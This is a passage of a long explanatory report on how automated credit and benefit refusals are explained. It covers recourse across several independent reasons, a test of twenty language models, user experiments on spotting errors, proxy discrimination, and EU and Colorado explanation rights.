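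The algorithm didn't account for when the courses ran. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants with a counterfactual explanation mostly followed it anyway, and their successful students needed an average of 2.90 terms. Successful students of participants with a list needed 2.47, because more of those participants looked for a faster combination. Participants still liked the lists less. The experiment shows that exact advice can lead people to ignore what they know about their own circumstances. It doesn't show that a denial notice is good enough, because credit applicants have a harder task than these participants, who saw only four skills and knew that improving any of them would help.

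### When several reasons are each enough

In a points table, one large improvement can make up for several weaknesses, but not when a system can refuse people under any one of several separate rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family. A language model was given the rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home.

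The explanation is true and faithful to the rules, and no single reason would have done better. The same can happen in lending, where some grounds for refusal are automatic. If a lender rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy and everyone who has defaulted on one of its own loans, an applicant with both problems will still be rejected after resolving only one.

Whether a reason gives recourse depends on how it overlaps with the others. In this analysis, a reason is a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal whatever the other facts are. Changing some of the facts can reverse the decision only if they include at least one fact from every reason. Mathematicians call such a collection a hitting set. In symbols, if the reasons are *R*₁ to *R*ₖ and *C* is the set of facts that the explanation cites and the person may change, then

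$$\text{changing } C \text{ can reverse the decision}\iff C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } i$$

If the person leaves every fact in one reason unchanged, those facts are still enough for refusal. If they change at least one fact in every reason, the remaining facts no longer guarantee refusal, so some way of changing those facts must reverse the decision. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so acting on an explanation that cites only one of them can't reverse the refusal. More generally, changing only the facts in one reason can reverse the decision only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

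The result also applies to scores, and it gives the right answers for the applicant in the points table. The maximum score is 510. She loses 150 points on payment record, utilisation and history length, so she would score only 360 even with perfect inquiries. She loses 120 on payment record, utilisation and inquiries, so she would score only 390 even with a perfect history length. These two combinations are her only reasons in this sense, because any other combination that keeps her below 400 contains one of them. Payment record and utilisation are in both, so perfecting either one is enough. If she changed neither of those, she would have to perfect both history length and inquiries, because each is in only one.

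### A test of twenty language models

Arunkumar V tested how often explanations written by language models meet this condition. The study uses seven rule systems, four of which control access to files and computing resources. The other three are simplified versions of the US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, an explanation that correctly cited only one reason was almost never enough to reverse a refusal that had several. The exception was a system whose reasons all involve the same fact about the user's role.

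Twenty models received the rules, a request and the decision, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences. One of them, Qwen3-14B, also extracted the facts cited in each explanation, including its own. A program then calculated whether any change to those facts could reverse the decision. What the person had asked for stayed fixed, so a student refused one type of grant couldn't succeed by applying for another. The author checked the extraction on 200 explanations, and the human and automatic labels led to the same verdict for 95% of them.

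When a refusal had several reasons, five leading commercial models offered recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. The eleven smallest models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 23% to 70%. Performance fell in every group as the number of reasons increased. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that offered recourse.

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models asked for every rule | Four open models that reason first | Commercial models | Facts that must change, on average |
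|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The bottom row is based on only 34 refusals. When the commercial models were allowed to reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% in that row, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

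The simplest remedy was to add one sentence to the instructions asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This improved all 14 downloadable models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B rose from 23% to 84%. The commercial models gained at most 5 points. In a smaller test on three models, asking the models what the person should change made almost no difference, but giving them a computed list of every reason raised the average to 95%. Asking for every rule also made explanations longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal.

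When a refusal had several reasons, explanations that gave a correct reason were no more likely than others to offer recourse, so checking the reasons for correctness did not identify the bad explanations. Three of the twenty models also judged the explanations, including their own, and rated the reasons correct in 84% to 89% of cases. The best of the three could identify the failures almost perfectly when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender that tests its reasons only for faithfulness could therefore miss this problem.

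The measure is generous because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. When three of the small models had to specify what to change, following their advice exactly reversed the decision in 17% to 21% of cases, compared with 25% to 34% under the generous measure. But the study can't show how common such refusals are in real life because it counts every possible combination of facts equally. Applicants with many disqualifying facts are probably far more common in the test than among real families.

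The study shows a problem with American lenders' customary limit of four reasons. If five rules each bar an applicant and have no facts in common, someone who corrects everything on an accurate list of four is still barred by the fifth. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of benefit decisions include every reason or at least a statement that more than one applies. That statement would take one sentence and would stop people from assuming that one correction will be enough.

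### Reasons that nobody can act on

A lender that chose which reasons to give solely to offer recourse would leave out reasons that people need for other purposes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age weighed most in the decision. Telling the applicant only about debt and income offers recourse, at least in principle, but hides the main reason. The applicant can't get younger, but if they know the bank used their age, they may be able to challenge the decision.

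Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations designed for recourse shift responsibility from the institution to the individual. They compare the bank to a landlord who tells tenants that a fire wouldn't have spread if they had owned no furniture, when the building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. A single decision by a complex model may also have thousands of counterfactual explanations, so a company can search for one that suits it. They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, and should name the features that mattered most even if nobody can change them.

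Their argument about what recourse can hide is convincing, but their alternative, principal reasons, is less definite than it sounds. They offer no method for finding the features that mattered most, and the result can depend on the reference applicant and on how the lender divides joint effects among features. So a lender that wanted to hide its use of age would have some room to do so with principal reasons too.

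Reasons that applicants can't change, such as bankruptcy, are also important for finding errors. An applicant who has never been bankrupt but sees "bankruptcy" on the notice knows that the record is wrong. Cheon and colleagues treat a history of late payments as unchangeable, so it always gets a responsiveness score of zero. A list of reasons based on their scores would never include it, even for an applicant who could reverse the decision by having another person's late payments removed from their credit report.

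Cheon and colleagues reply that other methods, such as audits for discrimination, can serve the other purposes. Audits can detect discrimination that shows up only across many applicants, which no single notice can reveal. But they would often miss errors, because an auditor who sees a late payment in the data usually can't tell that it never happened, while the applicant can.

A lender could serve both aims by keeping the principal reasons and adding a statement about recourse. The applicant with 350 points would see that her short history counted against her most and that lower utilisation could have got her the loan. Regulation B doesn't require the added statement. A lender that provided it would have to decide how much of its scoring to reveal, and whether to honour the advice if it changed its model before she reapplied.

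## Whether people can use the explanation to spot mistakes

Some applicants are refused credit because of a mistake. Their credit report may contain another person's debt, or the model may have ignored something important in their favour. They can challenge the decision only if they notice the mistake, and the explanation may be the only evidence they have.

Here, people understand an explanation if they can use it, for example to tell a sound decision from a faulty one. Researchers can test this by having people judge decisions and counting the correct answers. Many studies instead ask people how clear or helpful they found an explanation, which measures how well informed they feel. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

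### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The most detailed test on credit decisions comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 UK adults judged five invented credit applications online. For each one, they saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation. The researchers asked them to imagine being the applicant, treat the profile as correct, and accept or challenge the decision. They also warned participants that the algorithm could make errors, and paid them for every correct answer.

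The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers built from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were wrong:

- **Wrong data:** the algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Overreliance on one feature:** the algorithm refused someone because of recent debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of their available credit.
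- **A missing feature:** the algorithm never considered an applicant's income of £280,000.

Participants could find the first error by comparing two entries. The other two were faults in the algorithm's logic, so participants had to judge whether the refusal made sense.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The *data description* listed everything available to the algorithm, including items it didn't use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The *feature list* covered only the features the algorithm considered, and showed how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The *combined* version added the source and average for each of those features. The last version added the exact *rule*, such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

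The table shows the percentage of correct judgments with the data description, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Decision | Data description | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
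| Missing feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |

People given the data description were slightly less likely to notice wrong data but much more likely to notice faulty logic. Almost everyone found the wrong data whichever explanation they read. Only about half of the best-performing group challenged the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income, compared with fewer than a third of those given the rule.

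Including the rule made people do worse on all three wrong refusals. The last two groups received explanations that differed only in whether they included the rule, and the group that saw it did worse by 2 points on the refusal with wrong data, 12 on the one with overreliance and 5 on the one with a missing feature.

The overall scores depend heavily on the researchers' choice of cases. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal, without reading any explanation, would have scored 80%. That is nearly as high as the data description group's score and higher than the 75% scored by the group given the rule. Participants weren't following this strategy, since nearly all accepted the correct refusal. But the data description came out ahead only because two of the five cases involved faulty logic. If most errors in real lending are errors in the data, the feature list might be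 slightly better.

### Why more information led to worse judgments

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that an error is easier to see when there is less to read, so the false debt collection account stood out less in the data description, which had the most entries. They cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which also found that extra information made a model's mistakes harder to detect. If so, the feature list had an advantage only because the algorithm used few features. If a model used hundreds, the feature list could be the longer document, and the advantage might disappear.

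The other hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sound. In the overreliance case, a reader with the rule learns that debt collection accounts lead to refusal, finds such accounts in the profile and concludes that the refusal is correct. A reader without the rule sees a high earner who uses little credit and has to judge whether refusing that person makes sense.

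The data description may also have done well because it set every item beside the average for past applicants, including items the algorithm ignored, which made an exceptional income easy to notice. The other explanations covered only the features that the algorithm considered. This difference could explain part of the gap between the data description and the other explanations, but not the harm done by the rule, because the two combined versions displayed the same items. The rule's effect is therefore better evidence for the second hypothesis. Belton and colleagues call both hypotheses speculative because they didn't design the experiment to find out how people process explanations.

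### Confidence and performance

The groups that judged worse felt better informed. Among participants with the data description, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. In the other three groups, 74% to 78% thought they had enough information and 76% to 78% were confident. The group with the rule was the most satisfied with the amount of information and made the most mistakes, so a bank that chose between these explanations by asking customers whether they had enough information would pick the one that left them least able to spot an error.

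The second hypothesis would explain this gap too. A clear rule lets readers reconstruct the decision, and succeeding at that may feel like understanding it. But the figures compare whole groups, so they don't show that the most confident individuals made the most mistakes. The difference in confidence was also modest, at 4 to 6 points.

Questions about the content of an explanation can mislead in the same way. The researchers showed participants a sixth application, which the algorithm had correctly refused, and asked three questions. About 84% of those who had seen a ranking of features could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those with the data description, which didn't include a ranking. Most people in every group knew that fewer debt collection accounts would help. The algorithm's general role was to compare profiles and flag risky ones for a person to review, but only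 46% of the data description group and 34% of the group with the rule chose that answer. An explanation can teach people which feature mattered most and still make them less likely to object when that feature mattered too much.

### What the experiment can't settle

Belton and colleagues didn't include a group without an explanation, because they thought they would learn little from having people judge decisions they knew nothing about. No group received a list of up to four phrases like the one in an American adverse action notice, either. The feature list comes closest, but it showed the importance and direction of every feature considered. The experiment therefore can't show whether a notice is better than no explanation, or whether a longer notice would be worse.

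The task was also easier than the one real applicants face. Participants had the correct profile next to the algorithm's data, while an applicant who suspects an error usually has to request a credit report and search it. The researchers had warned participants about errors, and three of the five decisions were wrong. But applicants know their own history, so they may recognise a false entry at once, and they have much more at stake than a small payment.

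People can also disagree about what counts as faulty logic. The researchers called a decision wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. A lender may have good reasons to refuse anyone with recent debts in collection, however much they earn, so a participant who accepted that refusal wasn't necessarily being careless.

The results are weak evidence against publishing scoring rules, as SCHUFA has done, because the lender followed its own rule in all five cases, and a published rule is best at exposing breaches of it. People can use SCHUFA's table to add up their points and find a mistake in the total. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that they would also question whether the points are sensible, although some people who complained to German advice centres did.

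### Other tests of performance

A smaller experiment found no clear benefit from feature lists. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people act as lenders and decide eight loan applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. One group worked alone. Another saw an AI system's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar past applications, a feature list based on SHAP, an if–then rule or three counterfactuals. The AI was wrong in three of the eight cases.

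Neither feature lists (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) improved accuracy enough to meet the standard Cau and Spano had set in advance. They required a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the explanation had no effect. With only about 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The FCA's experiment could detect a difference of 2 points because its groups had more than 2,000 people each.

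Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature lists, but a follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. The estimated gain in the log-odds of a correct decision was 0.87 when the AI was wrong, but a separate term of −0.84 almost cancelled it when the AI was right. If a larger study confirmed this, counterfactuals would be the reverse of the FCA's rule, making errors easier to catch while leaving readers less comfortable. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but they state this more firmly than these figures allow.

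People who are good at spotting errors may still be poor at other uses of an explanation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) covers systems that make recommendations to groups, not credit decisions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, work out how a change would alter it, and decide whether a given recommendation was an error. They were most accurate at detecting errors, although guessing would get half of those questions right. Working out the effect of a change was much harder and took nearly two minutes on average, about three times as long as detecting an error. A refused applicant deciding what to change faces this harder task, so the FCA's results may not apply to recourse.

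### What people prefer

When asked which explanations they prefer, people tend to favour fuller ones. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 698 people in the United States ranked six types of explanation for one of six decisions, such as a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a loan refusal. Overall, people gave the highest ratings to the complete explanation, which covered all the causes. But for the loan refusal they preferred two shorter types, a counterfactual and a comparison with an applicant who had got the loan.

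Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, tested explanations of the form "even if you had asked for a much smaller loan, you would still have been refused". Fifteen people compared this version with one that also named the feature responsible, such as a poor credit score. In cases of refusal, they chose the fuller version as more useful to the customer 80% of the time. That figure comes from 240 choices made by only 15 people, so it is weak evidence about applicants in general.

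Neither study tested whether the preferred explanation helped anyone judge a decision. In their comments, about a fifth of participants in the first study justified their rankings by pointing to features they considered important or irrelevant, often income and employment for the loan. Someone who already believes that lenders care most about income will probably like an explanation that mentions income, whether or not the model gave it much weight. People can therefore prefer explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

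Preferences also differed from performance in the career-counselling experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, whose participants liked ranked lists less than exact instructions but did about equally well with both. Preferences are better evidence of what people are willing to do than of how well an explanation works for them. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people chose between suggested changes to refused loan applications. Their choices revealed personal limits on how far they would change each feature, which a test with correct answers could not have measured.

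### What refused applicants do after a notice

Little field evidence shows whether real notices lead people to find and correct mistakes. The best figures are old. *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (CFPB, 2012) estimated that up to 44 million people a year saw their credit files in 2010 and 2011. Only about 1 million of them got the file from a credit bureau after an adverse action notice or a notice that their credit report had led to worse terms. Most of the others used a credit monitoring service or their free annual report.

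That is a small number compared with the number of refusals. The economist Carlos Ladeira estimates that between 11% and 23% of US households were refused credit in 2019. If the share was similar in 2010, at least 12 million households were refused, so fewer than one in ten would have requested the file because of a notice. The comparison is rough, since the years differ and some people will have checked their files another way. Others may have recognised the reasons as correct and seen no need to check.

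In 2011, the three national credit bureaus received about 8 million contacts from people disputing information in their records, though some people contacted more than one bureau. For disputes that went through the bureaus' shared electronic system, the companies that had supplied the data changed it in 61% of cases, deleted it in about 13% and confirmed it in 22%. Many large lenders automatically update an account with the latest balance whenever someone disputes it, so the 61% doesn't measure how often the data was wrong. The CFPB had no figures on how many disputes followed a refusal, or how many people later got credit because of a correction.

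A much larger field experiment shows that information about a credit score can change behaviour, but it didn't involve refusals. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) covers more than 400,000 people with student loans. Some received messages saying they could see their credit score and two reasons for it on the lender's website. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores. Borrowers who got them were also less likely to overestimate their score, which may be why they paid more promptly. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the score, and it doesn't show whether anyone found an error.

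Even an applicant who follows up a notice carefully can miss a mistake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, gave an example in its *Report to Congress Under Sections 318 and 319* (2004). Jane A. Smith applies for credit. The lender sends the credit bureau incomplete identifying details and receives Jane B. Smith's file. When Jane A. asks for her own file, the bureau requires more identification from her than it did from the lender, so it sends her the right one. She sees an accurate record and has no way to discover what went wrong. The FTC thought such mix-ups were uncommon, but couldn't establish how often they led to a refusal.

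### What a field study would need

The FTC wrote that to measure the harm, researchers would need a random sample of the files lenders had relied on when refusing people, the correct files from the same dates, and the lenders' help in working out which refusals the correct files would have reversed. It couldn't get this information in the time it had, and doubted whether more time would help.

A study of notices would need all of that, plus a comparison of different notices. A lender could randomly assign refused applicants to its usual notice or to one that also gave the recorded value, such as "two accounts in collection", and the name of the bureau that supplied it. Researchers would then use the bureaus' records to see who in each group requested a file, who disputed an entry, which entries changed and who later got credit, including from other lenders. They would also have to check the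 files for errors independently, because a low number of disputes could mean either that the records were accurate or that people had missed the errors.

The study would have to be large, because only some refusals result from an error. Suppose 2% do, and one in ten affected people gets the error corrected after receiving the usual notice. To detect an increase to two in ten by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 affected people, and so about 10,000 refused applicants, for each version of the notice. A large lender could reach that number, though checking so many files would be expensive.

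Regulation B allows a comparison group that gets no reasons at first, because a lender may wait for applicants to request them. These applicants would still receive the key factors behind their credit score if the lender had used one, so the cleanest comparison would come from a lender that doesn't use credit scores.

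## What regulators and courts need beyond a list of reasons

A regulator might be unable to tell whether a lender discriminates even if the lender's notices helped every refused applicant find the errors in their own record. Transparency is the extent to which a named audience can answer a stated question about a system from the information it receives. A document can therefore make a system transparent to one audience but not to another. SCHUFA's published table lets customers add up their own points, but checking whether the points match how often people default also requires repayment records.

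| Audience | Typical question | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is my record wrong, and what could I change? | Principal reasons, the recorded values and their source, any recourse |
| Court | Did the lender break the law in this case? | The applicant's file, similar applicants' results, records of why the lender built the model as it did |
| Regulator | Does the system disadvantage a protected group, and would another model do as well? | Results for all applicants by group, default rates, the chance to run and alter the model |
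| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | The whole model, its training data and its errors |

A court can learn more than a notice discloses because it can order the lender to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions. Terry Fischl's letter from GMAC contained one vague phrase, and the fuller reasons for the refusal came out only in the lawsuit. But someone has to sue first, and applicants whose notices are accurate and look harmless have little reason to.

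### A disparity that no notice shows

Suppose a lender's model takes points off for anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Suppose also that members of ethnic group B move more often than members of group A because they rent more often. The model has no information about ethnicity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under two years at address | 200 | 500 |
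| Approved among these | 60 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Two years or more at address | 800 | 500 |
| Approved among these | 640 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| **All approved** | **700 (70%)** | **550 (55%)** |

The lender sends 750 notices, all accurate. Many list "length of residence", which mentions no ethnic group. Refused applicants with the same record get the same list, whichever group they belong to. Someone has to compare approval rates across ethnic groups to find the 15-point gap. Even a complete set of the notices wouldn't reveal it, because they don't record ethnicity and the 1,250 approved applicants didn't get one.

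Length of residence is a proxy here, a feature that partly stands in for another. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on the question. A court that asks whether the lender treats people with the same record differently will find that it doesn't, because the approval rates within each row are equal, but a regulator that asks about the effect on group B will find a large one.

The gap alone doesn't show whether the lender could have avoided it. Suppose the lender refits the model without the feature and approves 65% of group A and 62% of group B, with almost no change in defaults. In that case, the feature helped the lender little and harmed group B a lot. If defaults rose by half instead, the lender would have a much better case for keeping the feature. And if a manager had picked the feature to keep group B out, the evidence would be in emails and development records. The notices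 would be the same in all three situations.

### Cases that went behind the notices

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in a case involving a feature of this kind. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unequal effects. No court ruled on the allegations, but the settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep written policies on its use of AI.

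An applicant to Earnest could have received an accurate reason, such as the default rate at their college, without learning anything about how the use of that rate affected Black applicants as a group. The attorney general needed the company's data and its testing records, or evidence that it had no such records. Similar cases now depend more on state law, because the CFPB no longer interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering unintended effects.

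The CFPB's examiners can inspect a lender's models directly, and in January 2025 the agency published findings from such inspections. Some credit card lenders had scoring models with more than 1,000 inputs. The examiners found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants, so they used freely available software to search for alternative models. Some alternatives appeared to predict about as well with smaller disparities. The examiners could not have done this search with only a list of reasons. They also directed lenders to test and validate the methods they use to select principal reasons. The CFPB doesn't name lenders in these reports, so outsiders can't check the findings.

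### Which explanation a regulator should ask for

Few regulators can study every lender's model in full. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator should demand when it can take in only a simplified description of a model. The description they consider explains the whole model rather than a single refusal. It is a short formula that uses a few weighted features to reproduce the model's scores as closely as possible.

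The regulator can either limit lenders to simple models that it fully understands and controls, or allow complex models and set the weights that must appear in the short formula. Under the second option, the lender can still do as it likes with everything the formula leaves out.

Let *f*ᴸ be the model the lender would prefer, which predicts repayment best, and *f*ᴿ the one the regulator would prefer. Let *x*ₛ be the features in the explanation, *x*ₜ the features in the simple model, and *β* the weights. Allowing complexity is better for the regulator exactly when

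$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^{L}-f^{R}-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]\;<\;\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^{R}-x_T^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]$$

An outright limit on model complexity is the better choice when the explanation leaves out more of the disagreement between lender and regulator than a simple model leaves out of the regulator's own preferred model. This happens when the disagreement is large or hard to describe, or when a simple model captures nearly all of the preferred one.

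The paper illustrates this with two features, past default and a home equity line of credit. The credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a downturn, when people who have borrowed against their homes get into financial trouble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of applicants have a past default, 30% have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. The lender's model subtracts 20 percentage points from the predicted chance of repayment for a past default and adds 10 for a credit line. The regulator agrees about past default but worries about a downturn, so it wants the credit line to subtract 5. In each case below, the regulator also sets the average prediction.

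| Policy | Average squared distance from the regulator's preferred model |
|---|---|
| Simple model that uses only past default | 5² × 0.21 = 5.25 |
| Full model, regulator sets the weight of past default | 15² × 0.21 = 47.25 |
| Full model, regulator sets the weight of the credit line | 0 |

(The 0.21 is the variance of a feature that 30% of people have, 0.3 × 0.7.) If the regulator asks which feature matters most in the lender's model, the answer is past default, which accounts for nearly five times as much of the variation in scores. But the regulator and the lender already agree about past default. For the regulator, explaining the credit line is better than banning complex models, and explaining past default is worse than a ban.

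The general result is that the explanation should use the features that best capture the disagreement, even if they have little influence on the average score. A regulator concerned about unequal approval rates should look at the features that best predict group membership. Lenders instead choose principal reasons by how much they lowered a score, so a regulator that collected those reasons would often miss the features it needs.

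To test the theory, the researchers used credit bureau records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were collections of decision trees that used 518 features, while the simple models and explanations used five. The models approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The approval gap is the approval rate for the majority minus the rate for ethnic and racial minorities.

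| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.6 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, explanation uses the features that best predict repayment | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, explanation uses the features that best predict group membership | 0.0 | 0.103 |

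Both kinds of explanation gave a smaller gap and better predictions than either simple model, and the targeted kind removed the gap almost entirely. In a second test, where the regulator cared only about accuracy in a downturn, targeting the explanation barely helped, and the error rounded to 0.156 with or without targeting. The lender also did worse than the paper's summary suggests. It gives a downturn one-fifth of the weight, so its average error was 0.131 under the targeted explanation, 0.142 under the regulator's simple model and 0.123 under its own simple model. The lender therefore gains from the targeted explanation only compared with the regulator's simple model.

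A bigger weakness is that a simple model with only five features is very crude. SCHUFA's new score has twelve criteria, and the simple models in the FinRegLab and Stanford study had 44 features. A good interpretable model of that size might close much of the gap in accuracy, which would strengthen the case for a limit. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how repayment depends on the features and what the lender would do if left alone, and that it has data on group membership. Blattner and colleagues had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

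The main conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. A regulator has to decide what it is worried about before it can choose a useful explanation, and a summary that is accurate about the model overall can miss that concern.

### The European standard

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who is subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether this right applied to credit bureaus, which produce scores but leave the decision to lenders.

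The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman in Germany who had been unable to get a loan had asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it worked out her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. Without the court's ruling, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not owe her one and the lender wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

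The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the judgment left open how much information the person should get. The EU's highest court answered that question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information. She asked another Austrian court to enforce that decision, and it asked the EU court what the company had to do in practice.

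The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

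Following that suggestion would require more than an American notice contains. A lender would have to provide something close to a counterfactual, such as "with two fewer late payments, you would have passed". Attributions alone can't supply this, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed, so the company would have to run its model on altered data. The word "actually" also matters, because an explanation based on a simpler imitation of the model would describe principles that the company never applied.

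The court was right that a formula alone would be useless to most applicants. The FCA's experiment even suggests that an exact rule can make people worse at spotting a bad decision. But an expert working for a consumer organisation could do far more with the formula than with a plain-language summary, and SCHUFA's table shows that some formulas are simple enough for customers too. The ruling sets a minimum for applicants and doesn't stop a company from publishing more.

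According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, Dun & Bradstreet also withheld its calculation method and exact data sources under an Austrian law that generally removed the right of access whenever an answer would endanger a business secret. The court did not accept this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. It lets an official check whether the summary matches the secret method, even if the applicant never sees it. How well this works will depend on whether the official has the time and skill to examine the model.

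Two newer EU laws extend these rights. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The applicant can also state their view and ask for a review of the decision.

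Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of how a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in lending it may mainly cover cases that other laws miss. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since reopened the timetable for high-risk systems, and the proposed date for uses such as credit scoring is December 2027. The practical effect of Article 86 also depends on that timetable.

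The AI Act has separate rules for supervisors. They can see a high-risk system's technical documentation and training data, and can demand its source code if testing and documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies.

### Colorado's act and its rules

Among American states, Colorado has come closest to a general right of this kind. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes an act that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers technology that materially influences important decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care or public services. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review.

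The summary doesn't mention principal reasons, which appeared in an August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Much of that draft resembled the federal notice duty. It would have required companies to give specific reasons, and a company that couldn't accurately explain why its technology had influenced a decision would have broken the law. The draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, so a company could omit the size and direction of each factor's effect, as it can in a federal notice.

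In other respects the August draft asked for more. If a reason was based on an inference or a risk score, the company would have had to identify the inference or disclose the score, along with the data behind it. In one example, a bank sends an overdue credit card account to a debt collector after its system predicts that the customer is unlikely to pay, based on where they live, their credit score and their payment history. Federal law may not require any notice here, but the draft would have required the bank to tell the customer about the prediction and all three items. The company would also have had to name every source of its data on request.

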